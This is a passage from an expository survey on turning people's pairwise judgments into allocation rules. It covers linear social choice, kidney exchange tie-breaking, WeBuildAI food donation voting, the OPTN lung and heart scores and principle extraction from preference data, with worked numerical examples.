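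To create more disagreement, Baharav and colleagues kept only the two features that made people's directions vary most. The ordinary average now scored 0.3 and the angular mean 3.3. This difference is small in practice, because the worst-served person agreed with the angular mean on only 0.8% of pairs, compared with less than 0.1% for the ordinary average. The two sets of weights were still less than 3° apart, so they would order fewer than 2% of pairs differently. The geometric median, which minimises the average distance to people's arrows, did slightly better than the angular mean, at 4.5.

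Methods that don't use fixed weights did much better. A Borda vote on each batch of ten patients scored 11, and a variant that reduces people's influence after they help choose a patient scored 76. Few people would want to rank patients by lottery, but a lottery would score about 202, because a random order agrees with everyone on half of all pairs. So anyone choosing a rule has to weigh proportionality against how well the rule serves people overall.

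### When a pooled model overrules everyone

If everyone prefers A to B, the average weights will also favour A, because the score they give each option is the average of everyone's scores. But fitting a single set of weights to everyone's pooled choices can fail to favour A. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proved this and introduced "linear social choice", the study of voting where both the voters' preferences and the collective ranking must come from weighted sums of features.

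In their example, 60% of people have a weight of 1 on both X and Y, and 40% have a weight of −1 on X and ignore Y. They compare three options with (X, Y) values of (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). The 60% rank the options in that order and the 40% in reverse. If everyone answers consistently, the pooled model has a weight of about 0.27 on X and zero on Y. If two options are nearly identical, but the second has 0.01 less of X and 0.02 more of Y, everybody prefers the second, but the pooled model ranks the first higher. Adding near-copies of all three options to the survey doesn't solve the problem, because the model fits the answers almost as well when it gets such close pairs wrong.

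Ge and colleagues also prove that pooled fitting can contradict a consistent set of majority preferences, even when some set of weights would match all of them. They propose instead ranking options by how many others each one beats in a majority vote. They fill the ranking from the top down, allowing only rankings that some set of weights can produce and that respect every unanimous preference.

Later work looks for less drastic fixes. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows that replacing the weighted sum with a more flexible formula, such as a polynomial of fixed degree, isn't enough. But if the comparisons are chosen to cover all directions evenly and the options always differ by the same amount, a pooled weighted sum respects unanimous preferences under suitable assumptions, though it can still go against majorities. Kidney surveys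 with random pairs are closer to this ideal than the Moral Machine, whose designers built most dilemmas around particular contrasts.

In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) instead let each option's score depart slightly from the weighted sum. These departures can make the ranking respect both unanimity and majorities, but they don't carry over to options outside the data, where only the weights can be used. In their test on one real dataset, weights chosen to limit violations produced 16% fewer of them than ordinary pooled fitting did.

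Pooling also discards the information about who gave which answer, which matters to anyone who cares about inequality. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026), Ge, Halpern and colleagues prove that one comparison per person is enough to find the option with the highest average utility, if the analyst can ask enough people and choose the questions freely. Learning how unequally that utility is spread takes two comparisons per person, or one in which people also indicate how strong their preference is.

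### Whether combined preferences have moral authority

A perfectly proportional rule could still be a bad one. If 60% of respondents are prejudiced against some patients, their answers are evidence that the prejudice is common but don't justify it. Averaging can also produce a rule that nobody holds. None of the 100 people in the first example thinks that X and Y should count 0.6 to 0.4, so none could defend that exchange rate as their own. A forced answer may lack authority even for the person who gave it, but it is still counted. Flanigan and Si point out that someone torn between strong priorities may be unable to reach a "morally authoritative decision".

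One reply is that individual mistakes cancel out when many people's views are combined. Noothigattu and colleagues quote this argument from earlier work by Conitzer and colleagues. If 101 people each have an independent 60% chance of judging a case correctly, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But mistakes that people share, such as a common prejudice, don't cancel out. The argument also assumes that each case has a correct answer, whereas Ge and colleagues stress that people can legitimately disagree because they hold different values.

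Another reply appeals to fairness and doesn't depend on there being a correct answer. If reasonable people disagree and the rule will affect all of them, giving each person's view equal weight is fairer than letting an engineer decide. This is a good reason to consult people, but it doesn't determine how to combine their views. When 40 people care only about Y, a majority vote decides none of the disputed cases their way, averaging decides 37% their way, and the angular mean decides 40%. Supporters of each method could say that it treats everyone equally. Halpern and colleagues describe fitting a single score to conflicting judgments as a choice with normative trade-offs rather than a technical detail.

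Defenders can also appeal to legitimacy, since people often accept the result of an election even when they voted against it. But voters know what they are deciding, can argue about it beforehand and can reverse it later. The Moral Machine's designers built the website to study how people judge, and Noothigattu and colleagues realised only afterwards that its data could be used to automate decisions. Its users therefore never agreed to set a policy. Feffer and colleagues conclude that better voting methods can't replace debate between people whose values conflict, and that participatory projects may need to make room for it.

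Noothigattu and colleagues defend their proposal mainly by pointing to the lack of a better method. Philosophers have debated ethical principles for centuries without agreeing, and a car whose brakes have failed will hit someone whatever they conclude. This justifies having some rule, but that rule could instead be a lottery, staying on course, or principles that a public body such as the German ethics commission has published and can defend. The proposal also gives the vote a limited role. It applies only after every technical way of avoiding the accident and every legal constraint has failed to settle the matter, and designers could add further principles over time. Combined weights are much easier to defend as a way to choose among options that the law and agreed principles already permit than as a reason to override either.

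## Setting priorities in allocation algorithms

Freedman and colleagues used combined weights to break ties in a simulated kidney exchange, which is about the most modest use such weights can have in an allocation system. Other designers have used people's judgments as votes on where to send donated food, as points in the score that ranks American lung patients, and as the goal of a whole system for allocating hearts. The more influence these judgments have on the allocation, the more it matters who answered the questions and what they compared.

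### Breaking ties in a kidney exchange

Freedman and colleagues began by asking 100 people which features should count. The participants imagined a country writing a new policy for its kidney waiting list. Each of them named four features that the policy morally ought to take into account and four that it ought not to. Two researchers then sorted the answers into categories:

| Category | Ought to count | Ought not to count |
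|---|---|---|
| Age | 80 | 10 |
| Health behaviour, such as diet and drug use | 53 | 5 |
| Other health problems | 44 | 9 |
| Dependants | 18 | 5 |
| Criminal record | 9 | 4 |
| Expected future | 8 | 1 |

Freedman and colleagues kept only the top three features, because support fell sharply after that. An open question like this limits researchers' influence over the features but doesn't remove it. The instructions mentioned age as an example, which probably led more people to name it. People also name only what occurs to them, and the researchers acknowledge that many more might have accepted criminal record as a factor if asked directly. The same could be true of dependants, which later kidney surveys included.

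Each remaining feature then got two possible values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before the diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. This makes eight possible patients and 28 pairs. A new group of 289 people judged every pair, and the researchers used the logistic choice rule to estimate a score for each patient:

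| Patient | Comparisons won | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 30, light drinker, healthy | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30, light drinker, cancer | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30, heavy drinker, healthy | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70, light drinker, healthy | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30, heavy drinker, cancer | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70, light drinker, cancer | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70, heavy drinker, healthy | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70, heavy drinker, cancer | 6% | 0.003 |

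These scores are on a different scale from those in earlier examples. The probability of choosing A over B is A's score divided by the sum of both scores, so the first patient is chosen over the second 1/(1 + 0.236) = 81% of the time. Taking logarithms of the scores gives the familiar version of the rule.

Freedman and colleagues also estimated the scores from the three features. In that version, being 70 multiplies a patient's score by 0.09, heavy drinking by 0.13 and cancer by 0.29. The published table apparently lists these scores in a different order from the patients, so several appear next to the wrong patient. Once the order is corrected, both methods rank the eight patients identically.

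The algorithm first finds the largest number of transplants possible through donor swaps. If several sets of swaps reach that number, it picks the one whose patients have the highest total score. Suppose a patient with blood type A has a donor with type B, and two patients with type B each have a donor with type A. Only one of those two can swap with the first patient. An ordinary algorithm would choose between them arbitrarily, but this one picks the patient with the higher score. It never reduces the number of transplants to help a patient with a high score, because the survey didn't cover whether, say, two young patients should come before three old ones.

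In simulations of five years of daily matching, about 62% of patients found a match whether or not the algorithm used the priorities to break ties. All eight types of patient did about equally well without the priorities, but with them the highest-scoring type found a match nearly twice as often as the lowest-scoring type. Almost all of this difference was among pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB.

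The exact scores hardly mattered, however. Freedman and colleagues replaced them with evenly spaced ones, from 1 down to 0.993, and the matches were almost the same. When two sets of swaps differ in only one patient, only the ranking affects the result. The sizes of the scores can matter when the sets differ in more patients, as in a choice between saving the first and last patients in the table and saving the second and third. The first and last have the higher total under the original scores, 1.003 to 0.339, but the second and third have the higher total under the evenly spaced ones, 1.997 to 1.993. Such choices must have been too rare to make much difference.

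This is fortunate, because the sizes of the scores don't have the meaning that adding them up would require. Freedman and colleagues point out that the first patient's score is more than four times the second's because so few people would choose the second, which doesn't make saving the first four times as important. An exchange that used the same scores to decide how many transplants to give up for a favoured patient would wrongly treat their sizes as measures of importance.

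### Letting stakeholders' models vote

Freedman and colleagues recruited online workers with no particular connection to the exchange, whereas Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, worked with people their algorithm would affect. They partnered with 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit whose volunteers drive donated food to organisations that can use it. Somebody has to choose which organisation receives each donation, and that choice also determines how far a volunteer must drive. Always choosing the nearest organisation would reduce driving but could leave others with very little.

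Over a year, donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff used the researchers' tools to build models of their own judgments. When a donation comes in, each person's model ranks the possible recipients, and the Borda rule combines the rankings. The staff then see the algorithm's recommendations with an explanation.

With three possible recipients, the Borda rule gives two points for each first place and one for each second place. Suppose two volunteers' models rank a nearby shelter first, a food pantry second and a distant school third. Three models from other groups rank them in the reverse order because the school has received less food. The school gets 6 points, the pantry 5 and the shelter 4. If two more volunteers with the same views join, the shelter gets 8 points, the pantry 7 and the school 6. The food now goes to the shelter, although none of the original rankings have changed.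 Someone must therefore still decide how much each group's models should count.

Lee and colleagues report that participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs, trusted the resulting algorithm and saw it as fair. When tested on records of past donations, the algorithm distributed food more equitably than the human dispatchers had, and no less efficiently. Building the models also exposed inconsistencies in how the organisation's managers made decisions.

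Feeling confident in a model doesn't make it accurate, though, and Lee and colleagues say that the way people build their models may influence the beliefs they express. People may also trust a model partly because they took part. Lee and colleagues would not necessarily see that as a flaw, since they argue that participation makes a policy more legitimate as well as better informed. They cite software for setting school start times in Boston. Its designers wanted to reduce racial disparities but did not consider other values and constraints that mattered to the community. People objected, and the city never adopted the software.

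### Points for lung patients

In the United States, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the rules for allocating organs from deceased donors, and a federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), oversees the OPTN. For lungs, the OPTN ranks patients by a composite allocation score, a weighted sum of features such as medical urgency, expected survival after the transplant, biological traits that make a patient hard to match, and how easily the lungs can reach the patient. The OPTN calls this approach continuous distribution.

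According to Zilberstein and colleagues, the weights came from the analytic hierarchy process, which Thomas Saaty introduced in 1977. Participants compare pairs of features instead of pairs of patients. The OPTN lets anyone take part and asks which of two features, such as blood type and distance, is more important if all else is equal. In Saaty's method, participants also say how many times more important it is.

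Suppose Ines thinks urgency is twice as important as survival and six times as important as distance, and that survival is four times as important as distance. Her answers fill a comparison matrix, in which each number says how important the row's feature is compared with the column's:

| | Urgency | Survival | Distance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1 | 2 | 6 | 0.59 |
| Survival | 1/2 | 1 | 4 | 0.32 |
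| Distance | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.09 |

To find the weights, the analyst multiplies the three numbers in each row and takes the cube root, which gives 2.29, 1.26 and 0.35, then divides each by their total so that the weights sum to one. (Saaty's own method uses the matrix's principal eigenvector, which gives the same weights when there are three features.) Ines's answers aren't quite consistent. If urgency counts twice as much as survival, and survival four times as much as distance, urgency should count eight times as much as distance, but she said six. The calculated weights fall between the two, with urgency counting 6.6 times as much as distance.

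The importance of a feature depends on how much of it is at stake, which these questions don't specify. If Ines imagined a narrower range of distances than the score's scale covers, her weight on distance will be too low. Asking people to choose between two patients avoids this problem because each patient has a definite amount of each feature.

The public's answers also determined only part of the score. Valapour explains that several rounds of preference analysis led the OPTN to give 15% of the score to candidate biology and 20% to patient access. The committee that writes lung policy wanted further analysis of how different weights for urgency, survival and the ease of placing the lungs would affect patients.

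The OPTN's board has since changed the weights by emergency action. HRSA's *Changes to the Lung Composite Allocation Score (CAS) Now in Effect* reports that the weight on "placement efficiency", which now depends on the distance between the donor's and recipient's hospitals, rose from 10% to 15%, and that all the other weights fell proportionally. The goals were to shorten the typical journey, simplify logistics and improve compliance with the policy. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, a review of the lung system, found that under continuous distribution access seemed to have improved for women and short patients, but lungs were travelling further and more were going to patients out of the ranked order.

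The five percentage points added to placement efficiency reduced the other features' combined share of the score from 90% to 85%, so each lost about 6% of its points. Their exchange rates with each other stayed the same, but placement efficiency now counts about 59% more relative to each of them, leaving aside a change in how the OPTN rates distance.

The Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group, reports that the clinicians and lung recipients on the OPTN's lung committee unanimously opposed the change because they feared more urgent patients would die waiting. The change took effect in May 2026 without the usual public comment period beforehand. HRSA (2026) invited comments on the broader policy until July 3. The foundation also reports that the International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation criticised both the evidence for the change and the emergency procedure. According to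 RT Magazine, researchers who modelled the new weights found that they affected nearly 24% of the highest-priority candidates, and that emphasising distance is especially bad for hard-to-match patients, such as those with blood type O.

People's stated priorities were only one influence on the score, and the board could override them. But because the weights were published, everyone could see what the board had changed and by how much, which made it easier for the committee and patient groups to object.

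The OPTN has not adopted such a score for hearts. Its present rules sort adult patients into six tiers by urgency. HRSA had told the heart committee to pause its work on continuous distribution "until further notice", according to minutes published by OPTN (2025). Members objected that the present system was flawed and that a long pause could waste years of work. More than 60% of patients in the most urgent adult tier were there because their doctors had requested an exception, so the written criteria alone no longer determined who came first. In October 2026, Zilberstein and colleagues still described a composite score for hearts as under consideration.

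### Asking about outcomes instead of patients

Zilberstein and colleagues argue that asking people to compare patients or features confuses means with ends. Someone might give a heart to the sicker of two patients because they want fewer people to die while waiting. But very sick patients sometimes die soon after a transplant, so a rule that always favours them could save fewer years of life than the respondent expects. A person looking at a single pair of patients can't work out these effects. Zilberstein and colleagues therefore ask people what they want the system to achieve and have a computer find a policy that achieves it.

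Their participants compared two versions of the whole heart system, as in this example:

| Outcome | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per donor heart | 9.7 | 10.4 |
| Patients without a transplant who survive a year | 53.5% | 67.4% |
| Patients who get a transplant within a year | 77.1% | 75.2% |
| Transplant rate in disadvantaged communities | 62.6% | 57.2% |
| Transplant rate for patients who are hard to match | 26.0% | 26.8% |
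| Miles travelled per heart | 854 | 805 |

Participants could choose A or B, or say that it was too close to call. Questions like this can capture priorities about the whole rule that comparisons of two patients can miss, such as a fair share of hearts for disadvantaged communities.

The drawback is that people can also have moral views about means, which a table of outcomes does not let them express. Someone might want the system to save as many years of life as possible and still object to a rule that uses a patient's age or neighbourhood to do it. Zilberstein and colleagues eventually produced a policy that ranks patients by their predicted gain in years of life plus a correction from a neural network, but their questions did not cover whether this was an acceptable way to choose. A hospital could use comparisons of patients to find out which features people would forbid the algorithm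 to use, and comparisons of outcomes to set goals within those limits.

### How answers eliminate weights

Each answer rules out some possible weights. Suppose Hanna cares only about years of life and survival on the waiting list, that both outcomes are on a scale from 0 to 1, and that her weights are w and 1 − w. System A has 0.8 for years of life and 0.3 for survival, and system B has 0.4 and 0.6. Hanna should choose A if

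0.8w + 0.3(1 − w) > 0.4w + 0.6(1 − w)

which is true when w is greater than about 0.43. If she picks A, the algorithm discards every smaller value. It can then choose a question that tips at about 0.71, the middle of what remains. If every question halved the range, five of them would reduce it to 1/32 of its original width.

With six outcomes, the possible weights form a five-dimensional region, and each answer rules out part of it. The algorithm uses up to 30 questions, each chosen to cut through the middle of the remaining region. If the result isn't precise enough, it switches to a slower method, which starts with a list of millions of candidate sets of weights and removes those that the answers have ruled out. This second stage guarantees a chosen level of precision if the answers are accurate and the person does add up weighted outcomes. Zilberstein and colleagues assume a weighted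 sum partly because they prove that, without some such structure, the number of questions needed can grow exponentially with the number of outcomes.

Weights inferred from about 40 answers by each of the 26 participants correctly predicted 75.8% of their answers to ten new random questions, and none of the language models tested did better. Many of the errors were small, and accuracy rises to 91.2% if a prediction also counts as correct when the weights favoured the wrong option by no more than 0.1.

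These were the average weights:

| Outcome | Average weight | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Survival on the waiting list | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Transplant within a year | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Transplants for patients who are hard to match | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Transplants in disadvantaged communities | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Distance travelled | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Zilberstein and colleagues recruited participants through academic communities. Of the 26 participants, 14 had doctorates, 16 were aged 35 or under, and 15 lived in the Northeast of the United States. In describing the sample, they don't say whether anyone had experience of transplants. Another 22 people quit after an average of about eight questions. If they found the trade-offs especially hard or objectionable, the results leave out the views that fit a weighted sum worst.

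The researchers note that the number of participants, 26, is comparable to the number of large heart transplant centres in the country, but this isn't relevant because the participants didn't each represent a centre. The averages are rough estimates even of what similar academics think. The standard errors for the top two weights are about 0.03 and 0.04, so another 26 people from the same communities could plausibly put survival on the waiting list first.

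### From weights to a policy

Zilberstein and colleagues averaged the weights and trained a policy to maximise the result, using records of donors and patients from January to March 2019. They then simulated April to December of that year and compared four ways of allocating the hearts:

| Outcome | Present rules | Largest predicted gain first | Trained policy | Perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
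| Years of life gained per heart | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| Survival on the waiting list | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Transplant within a year | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Disadvantaged communities | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Hard to match | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| Miles per heart | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Share of the best possible score | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

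The last column shows the allocation an optimiser would produce given advance data on which donors and patients would arrive. The trained policy achieves 95% of that allocation's score, and the present rules achieve 66%.

Most of this improvement doesn't depend on people's answers. A simple rule that gives each heart to the patient with the largest predicted gain in years of life scores 0.92 without any elicited weights, and adding the weights raises the score by only 0.03. That small gain is still valuable, because the trained policy raises the transplant rate in disadvantaged communities from 60.8% to 66.2% while giving up about a tenth of a year of life per heart.

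The trained policy does better than the present rules on every outcome except distance. Unless someone cares a great deal about distance, they should prefer the trained policy whatever their other weights are. The weak sample therefore matters less for this choice than for the choice between the trained policy and the simple rule, because each of those is better on some outcomes.

The table also shows that a large weight has little effect when the options barely differ on that outcome. Survival on the waiting list has the second-highest weight, but the four allocations differ on it by only 0.3 percentage points, so it has almost no influence on which one is best. In the example question, the two options differed on it by about 14 points. Zilberstein and colleagues deliberately chose hypothetical outcomes so that the weights would remain usable if the range of possible policies changed. This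 works if people's priorities are linear, but otherwise weights inferred from such large differences may be wrong for the small differences that real policies produce.

A more serious concern is that the figures for years of life are predictions. Nobody knows how long a patient would have lived with a heart that went to someone else, so the researchers estimate it with a statistical model. A rule that picks the patient with the highest predicted gain will tend to pick patients whose gain the model overestimates, and the simulation then counts the extra years as real. This could explain part of the gap between 4.53 and more than 10 years. It would inflate the results of both new policies but not those of the present rules, which don't use these predictions.

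### Adapting the questions to the answers

Adaptive questioning meant that participants in the heart study had far fewer questions to answer. In simulations by Zilberstein and colleagues, random questions had not reached the desired precision after 250 answers, while questions chosen to split the range of weights still possible reached it after around 50 or fewer. But the simulated people had fixed linear weights, as the algorithm assumed.

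Keswani and colleagues tested what happens when the assumptions fail. They simulated people answering up to 50 questions about pairs of options and compared random questions with two adaptive methods. One of these asks about the pair closest to a tie under the current estimate. The other is Bayesian and chooses the question that should reduce uncertainty most. The results depended on what was wrong with the assumptions:

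| Departure from the assumptions | Result of adapting the questions |
|---|---|
| Random errors in the answers | The Bayesian method still does better than random questions |
| Weights that vary from one question to the next | Little or no advantage |
| A few interactions between features | Still an advantage |
| Many interactions or many missing features | The advantage mostly disappears |
| If-then rules instead of a weighted sum | At best a small advantage, and sometimes slightly worse |
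| A change of priorities, with five features | The Bayesian method usually recovers |
| A late change of priorities, with ten features | Often no better than random questions, and sometimes worse |

When the model is badly wrong, adaptive questions usually waste effort without doing much harm. They do the clearest harm when people change their priorities late and there are many features. Each adaptive question is based on earlier answers, so after a change the questions still focus on distinctions that mattered under the old priorities. Random questions are less efficient at first, but they don't depend on earlier answers.

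The heart study had six outcomes and one session per person, so people changing their minds partway through is less of a concern than in a two-week kidney survey, but the study is more vulnerable to mistaken answers. Adaptive methods select questions where the options are nearly equal, which people answer least consistently. If an algorithm discards weights after each answer, a single mistake can permanently rule out the person's true weights. Zilberstein and colleagues reduce this risk by allowing a small margin of error each time weights are discarded. With noisy answers, their method had 30% less error than a competing method that needed about the same number of questions.

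Adaptive data are also tied to the model that selected the questions, as Keswani and colleagues note from earlier research, and may be a poor basis for fitting a different one. If a team later suspects that people use thresholds, the algorithm may not have selected the questions that would reveal them. Mixing in some random questions from the start would help. The heart survey ended with ten random questions that tested the weights, but ten per person are too few to show whether the errors came from careless answers or from a rule that no weighted sum can represent.

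### Lay people, experts and patients

These four projects recruited very different people, but none asked lay people, experts and patients the same questions, so they don't show how much the three groups' weights differ. We can say more about what each group knows and stands to gain.

Doctors know the medical facts better than the public does, which makes it hard to compare the weights the two groups give. Freedman and colleagues say that whoever sets priorities in a real exchange should be able to get expert advice on, for example, the prognosis of someone with skin cancer in remission. They add that medical training doesn't seem especially helpful for judging how much it matters that a patient has small children. If doctors put less weight on a past cancer than the public does, this may be because they know it is less dangerous than it sounds. Giving both groups the same medical information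 would remove much of that difference, and any difference that remained would be better evidence that they disagree about values.

Patients and other stakeholders know what it is like to live under a policy, and Lee and colleagues regard this knowledge as one of the main reasons to involve them. Stakeholders also have their own interests. A volunteer driver benefits from short trips, and a patient with blood type O benefits from extra points for being hard to match. A panel of patients can also leave people out. The recipients on the lung committee already have their transplants, while someone who is too ill to attend a meeting, or whose doctor never put them on the waiting list, has no say.

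The general public has less of a personal stake in who comes first, and everyone is a potential donor or patient. But an exercise open to anyone, like the OPTN's, attracts people who have heard of it and care enough to answer. They may be no more typical of the public than the academics in the heart study.

In the dispute over lungs, the clinicians and patients on the committee agreed, but the board overruled them. Designers of an allocation system therefore have to decide how a panel's weights will be used as well as who sits on the panel. It would help to estimate each panel's weights separately and simulate the policy that each set implies. If the policies for doctors, patients and the public are nearly the same, it hardly matters whose weights the system uses. If they differ, the simulations would show which patients gain or lose under each panel's priorities before anyone combines the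 weights.

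## Extracting principles in ordinary language from the same choices

Principle extraction turns the same kind of choices used to fit a utility model into a short list of sentences that a patient or committee member can read and dispute. It also doesn't need an analyst's table of features. With a utility model, a panel of doctors and a panel of patients may disagree about the weights, but both have to express their views through the features in that table.

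To decide who gets the next kidney, something has to apply the list to the next pair of patients. This could be a language model or a simple count of how many principles favour each patient. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, call this the executor. The list usually has no weights, so when two principles conflict, the executor has to supply them.

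### How the extraction works

In constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model uses it to judge texts. Findeis and colleagues reversed this. Their method, Inverse Constitutional AI, starts with judgments and looks for a list of at most n principles that lets a language model reproduce as many of them as possible. Nobody can search through every possible list of sentences, so the method approximates the best one in five steps:

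1. A language model sees one pair at a time, along with the choice someone made, and proposes several principles that would explain it.
2. Software converts each principle into a row of numbers that reflects its meaning, and groups principles with similar numbers.
3. The software keeps one principle from each group, picked at random.
4. For every pair in the data, a language model decides whether each remaining principle favours the first option, the second or neither. The software compares these votes with the real choices.
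5. The software drops principles that don't help or that apply to fewer than 10% of the pairs. It ranks the rest by right votes minus wrong votes and keeps the top few.

Findeis and colleagues check the list by having a language model use it to judge pairs that played no part in the extraction. In one test they took people's choices between chatbot answers and reversed them all, so that the answer people had rejected counted as the preferred one. When asked for the better answer without a list, GPT-4o matched 27% of the reversed choices. With a list extracted from 65 reversed examples, it matched 66%, so the list carried information about the choices. But GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older model, did no better than chance with the same lists, apparently because it couldn't override its usual judgments of which answer is better.

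### Three kidney choices

Suppose a respondent, Samir, makes three choices, and a language model proposes principles to explain each one:

| | Samir chooses | Over | Proposed principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 years to gain, two dependants, 2 years waiting | 15 years to gain, no dependants, 3 years waiting | Prefer the patient with more dependants. Prefer the patient whose family relies on them. |
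| 2 | 18 years to gain, one dependant, 1 year waiting | 8 years to gain, one dependant, 4 years waiting | Prefer the patient who would gain more years of life. |
| 3 | 12 years to gain, no dependants, 6 years waiting | 12 years to gain, no dependants, 1 year waiting | Prefer the patient who has waited longer. Prefer a patient who has waited six years. |

The software groups the two principles about family and the two about waiting, then keeps one from each group at random. It could keep the one about waiting exactly six years, which is useless for most other pairs. Henneking and Beger (2025), in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, found this problem in chatbot data, where one extracted principle favoured answers that engaged with the user's interest in a particular hot sauce. They asked the model for more general principles and kept the one closest to the centre of each group.

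If the general versions survive, the test gives these results:

| Principle | Choice 1 | Choice 2 | Choice 3 | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More dependants | Right | Neither | Neither | +1 |
| More years to gain | Neither | Right | Neither | +1 |
| Longer wait | Wrong | Wrong | Right | −1 |

The final list has two principles: prefer the patient with more dependants, and prefer the patient who would gain more years. It explains choices 1 and 2, but the executor has to guess on choice 3.

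Samir may well care about waiting time, since he favoured the patient who had waited longer when other things were equal. A small weight on waiting would fit all three of his choices. But the test scores each principle separately, so a real but minor consideration counts as wrong whenever a stronger one overrides it.

### The missing rule for conflicts

Now take the familiar choice between patient A, with 20 years to gain and no dependants, and patient B, with 10 years and two dependants. They have waited equally long. One of Samir's principles favours A and the other favours B:

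| Executor | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Majority vote of the principles | Tie |
| Strict priority for dependants | B |
| Strict priority for years | A |
| A language model | Depends on which principle it treats as more important |

Samir's three choices contain no conflict between years and dependants, so no method could work out his exchange rate from them. But more data would not solve the problem. Suppose he answers a hundred more questions and always treats a dependant as worth three years, while another respondent always treats a dependant as worth eight. Extraction could easily produce the same two sentences for both, although Samir would give this kidney to A and the other respondent would give it to B.

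Near-duplicate principles can act as accidental weights. If the list also included "prefer the patient who benefits most from the transplant", a majority vote would favour A by two to one. When Findeis and colleagues dropped the steps that remove duplicates, performance fell on two datasets but rose on two others. They suspect that repetition helps when a principle conflicts strongly with the model's own tendencies.

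The difficulty extends beyond short lists. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) compares applying principles to interpreting the law, and points out that principles such as avoiding harm and respecting free speech don't specify in advance how to trade them off in borderline cases. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) studied the long documents that AI companies write to govern their models' behaviour. They generated more than 300,000 requests that set two legitimate values against each other, and twelve models gave substantially different answers to over 70,000 of them. Claude models tended to prioritise ethical responsibility, for example, while OpenAI's models favoured efficiency.

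### How much the executor matters

Clifford and colleagues measured the effect by keeping the list of principles fixed and changing the executor. They took three collections of people's preferences between chatbot answers and used six language models to extract lists of 30 principles from each. They also tried a refined method, in which they discarded weak principles early, then showed the language model cases where a middling principle had succeeded or failed and asked for a better version.

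| | Original lists | Refined lists |
|---|---|---|
| Choices reproduced by a language model | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Choices reproduced by majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Agreement between the language model and majority vote | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Agreement between majority vote and priority vote | 83.4% | 85.7% |

Guessing would reproduce 50% of the choices, so neither executor recovers people's preferences very well. With the original lists, the language model and the majority vote disagreed on more than a quarter of the pairs. Refining the lists reduced this to about a fifth, though both figures have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points.

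Some of this disagreement arises because many of the original principles were so narrow that they hardly ever applied, not because principles conflict. In one run, half of them applied to no more than 0.4% of the training pairs. When no principle applies, a majority vote has no votes to count, but a language model can still choose an answer based on its built-in preferences.

The bottom row of the table measures the missing rule more cleanly. A priority vote follows whichever applicable principle had the best record in the training data. It uses the same votes as the majority vote, so the two can differ only in how they combine those votes. They disagreed on about one pair in six with the original lists and one in seven with the refined ones.

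Refinement probably helps partly because it adds part of the missing rule to the principles. Several refined principles contain exceptions, such as one that favours the most correct and complete information "unless excessive detail obscures accuracy". A similar principle for allocating kidneys might be "prefer the patient with more dependants, unless the other patient would gain at least twice as many years". This would settle many conflicts between years and dependants, but a list with many considerations would need very many exceptions.

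Clifford and colleagues also tried to learn the missing rule from the votes, with little success. A decision tree reproduced fewer choices than the majority vote did, and a large collection of trees reproduced about as many. Part of the reason is that a single tree needs many endpoints to count votes. They prove that, when d is odd, a tree needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) endpoints to reproduce a majority vote of d principles exactly, which is 16,384 endpoints for 29 principles.

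When a language model uses a list of principles to reproduce people's choices, some of its accuracy may have nothing to do with the list. Henneking and Beger extracted principles from people's choices about how a chatbot should respond to harmful requests. A language model reproduced about 61% of the choices with the extracted list and 57% with an irrelevant list, which contained principles such as preferring cats to dogs. On artificial data made from five known principles, it reproduced 92% to 94% of the choices with the extracted lists and 62.5% with the irrelevant list. Extraction can therefore work well when choices follow a few principles, but people's ordinary choices were much harder to explain.

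The choice of language model also affects how each principle is interpreted. When two different models both judged a principle relevant to a pair, they agreed on which answer it favoured 72% of the time with the original lists and 73% with the refined ones. A single model repeating the task agreed with itself only about 81% of the time, so switching models adds about 8 points of disagreement to the roughly 19 already present.

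All of these figures come from preferences between chatbot answers, and they could be quite different for moral dilemmas. It is much easier to tell which of two patients has more dependants than which of two answers is clearer, so models should agree more about what each principle favours. But the principles would conflict far more often.

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, applied 21 principles to two sets of paired chatbot answers and found that the principles conflicted in only 15% to 20% of the pairs. In the rest, the relevant principles agreed or none applied. A kidney survey, by contrast, is designed to make considerations conflict. If two patients differ on five features, and each feature is equally likely to favour either patient, all five will favour the same patient in only one pair in sixteen.

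### Recovering the priorities from the choices

The choices themselves contain evidence about the missing rule. Buyl and colleagues counted how often people's choices agreed with each principle in the pairs where two principles conflicted. They treated each conflict as a contest between the two principles and used the logistic choice rule to give every principle a priority weight. For example, if people side with "more dependants" over "more years" in 70% of such conflicts, the weight of "more dependants" would be about 0.85 higher than that of "more years".

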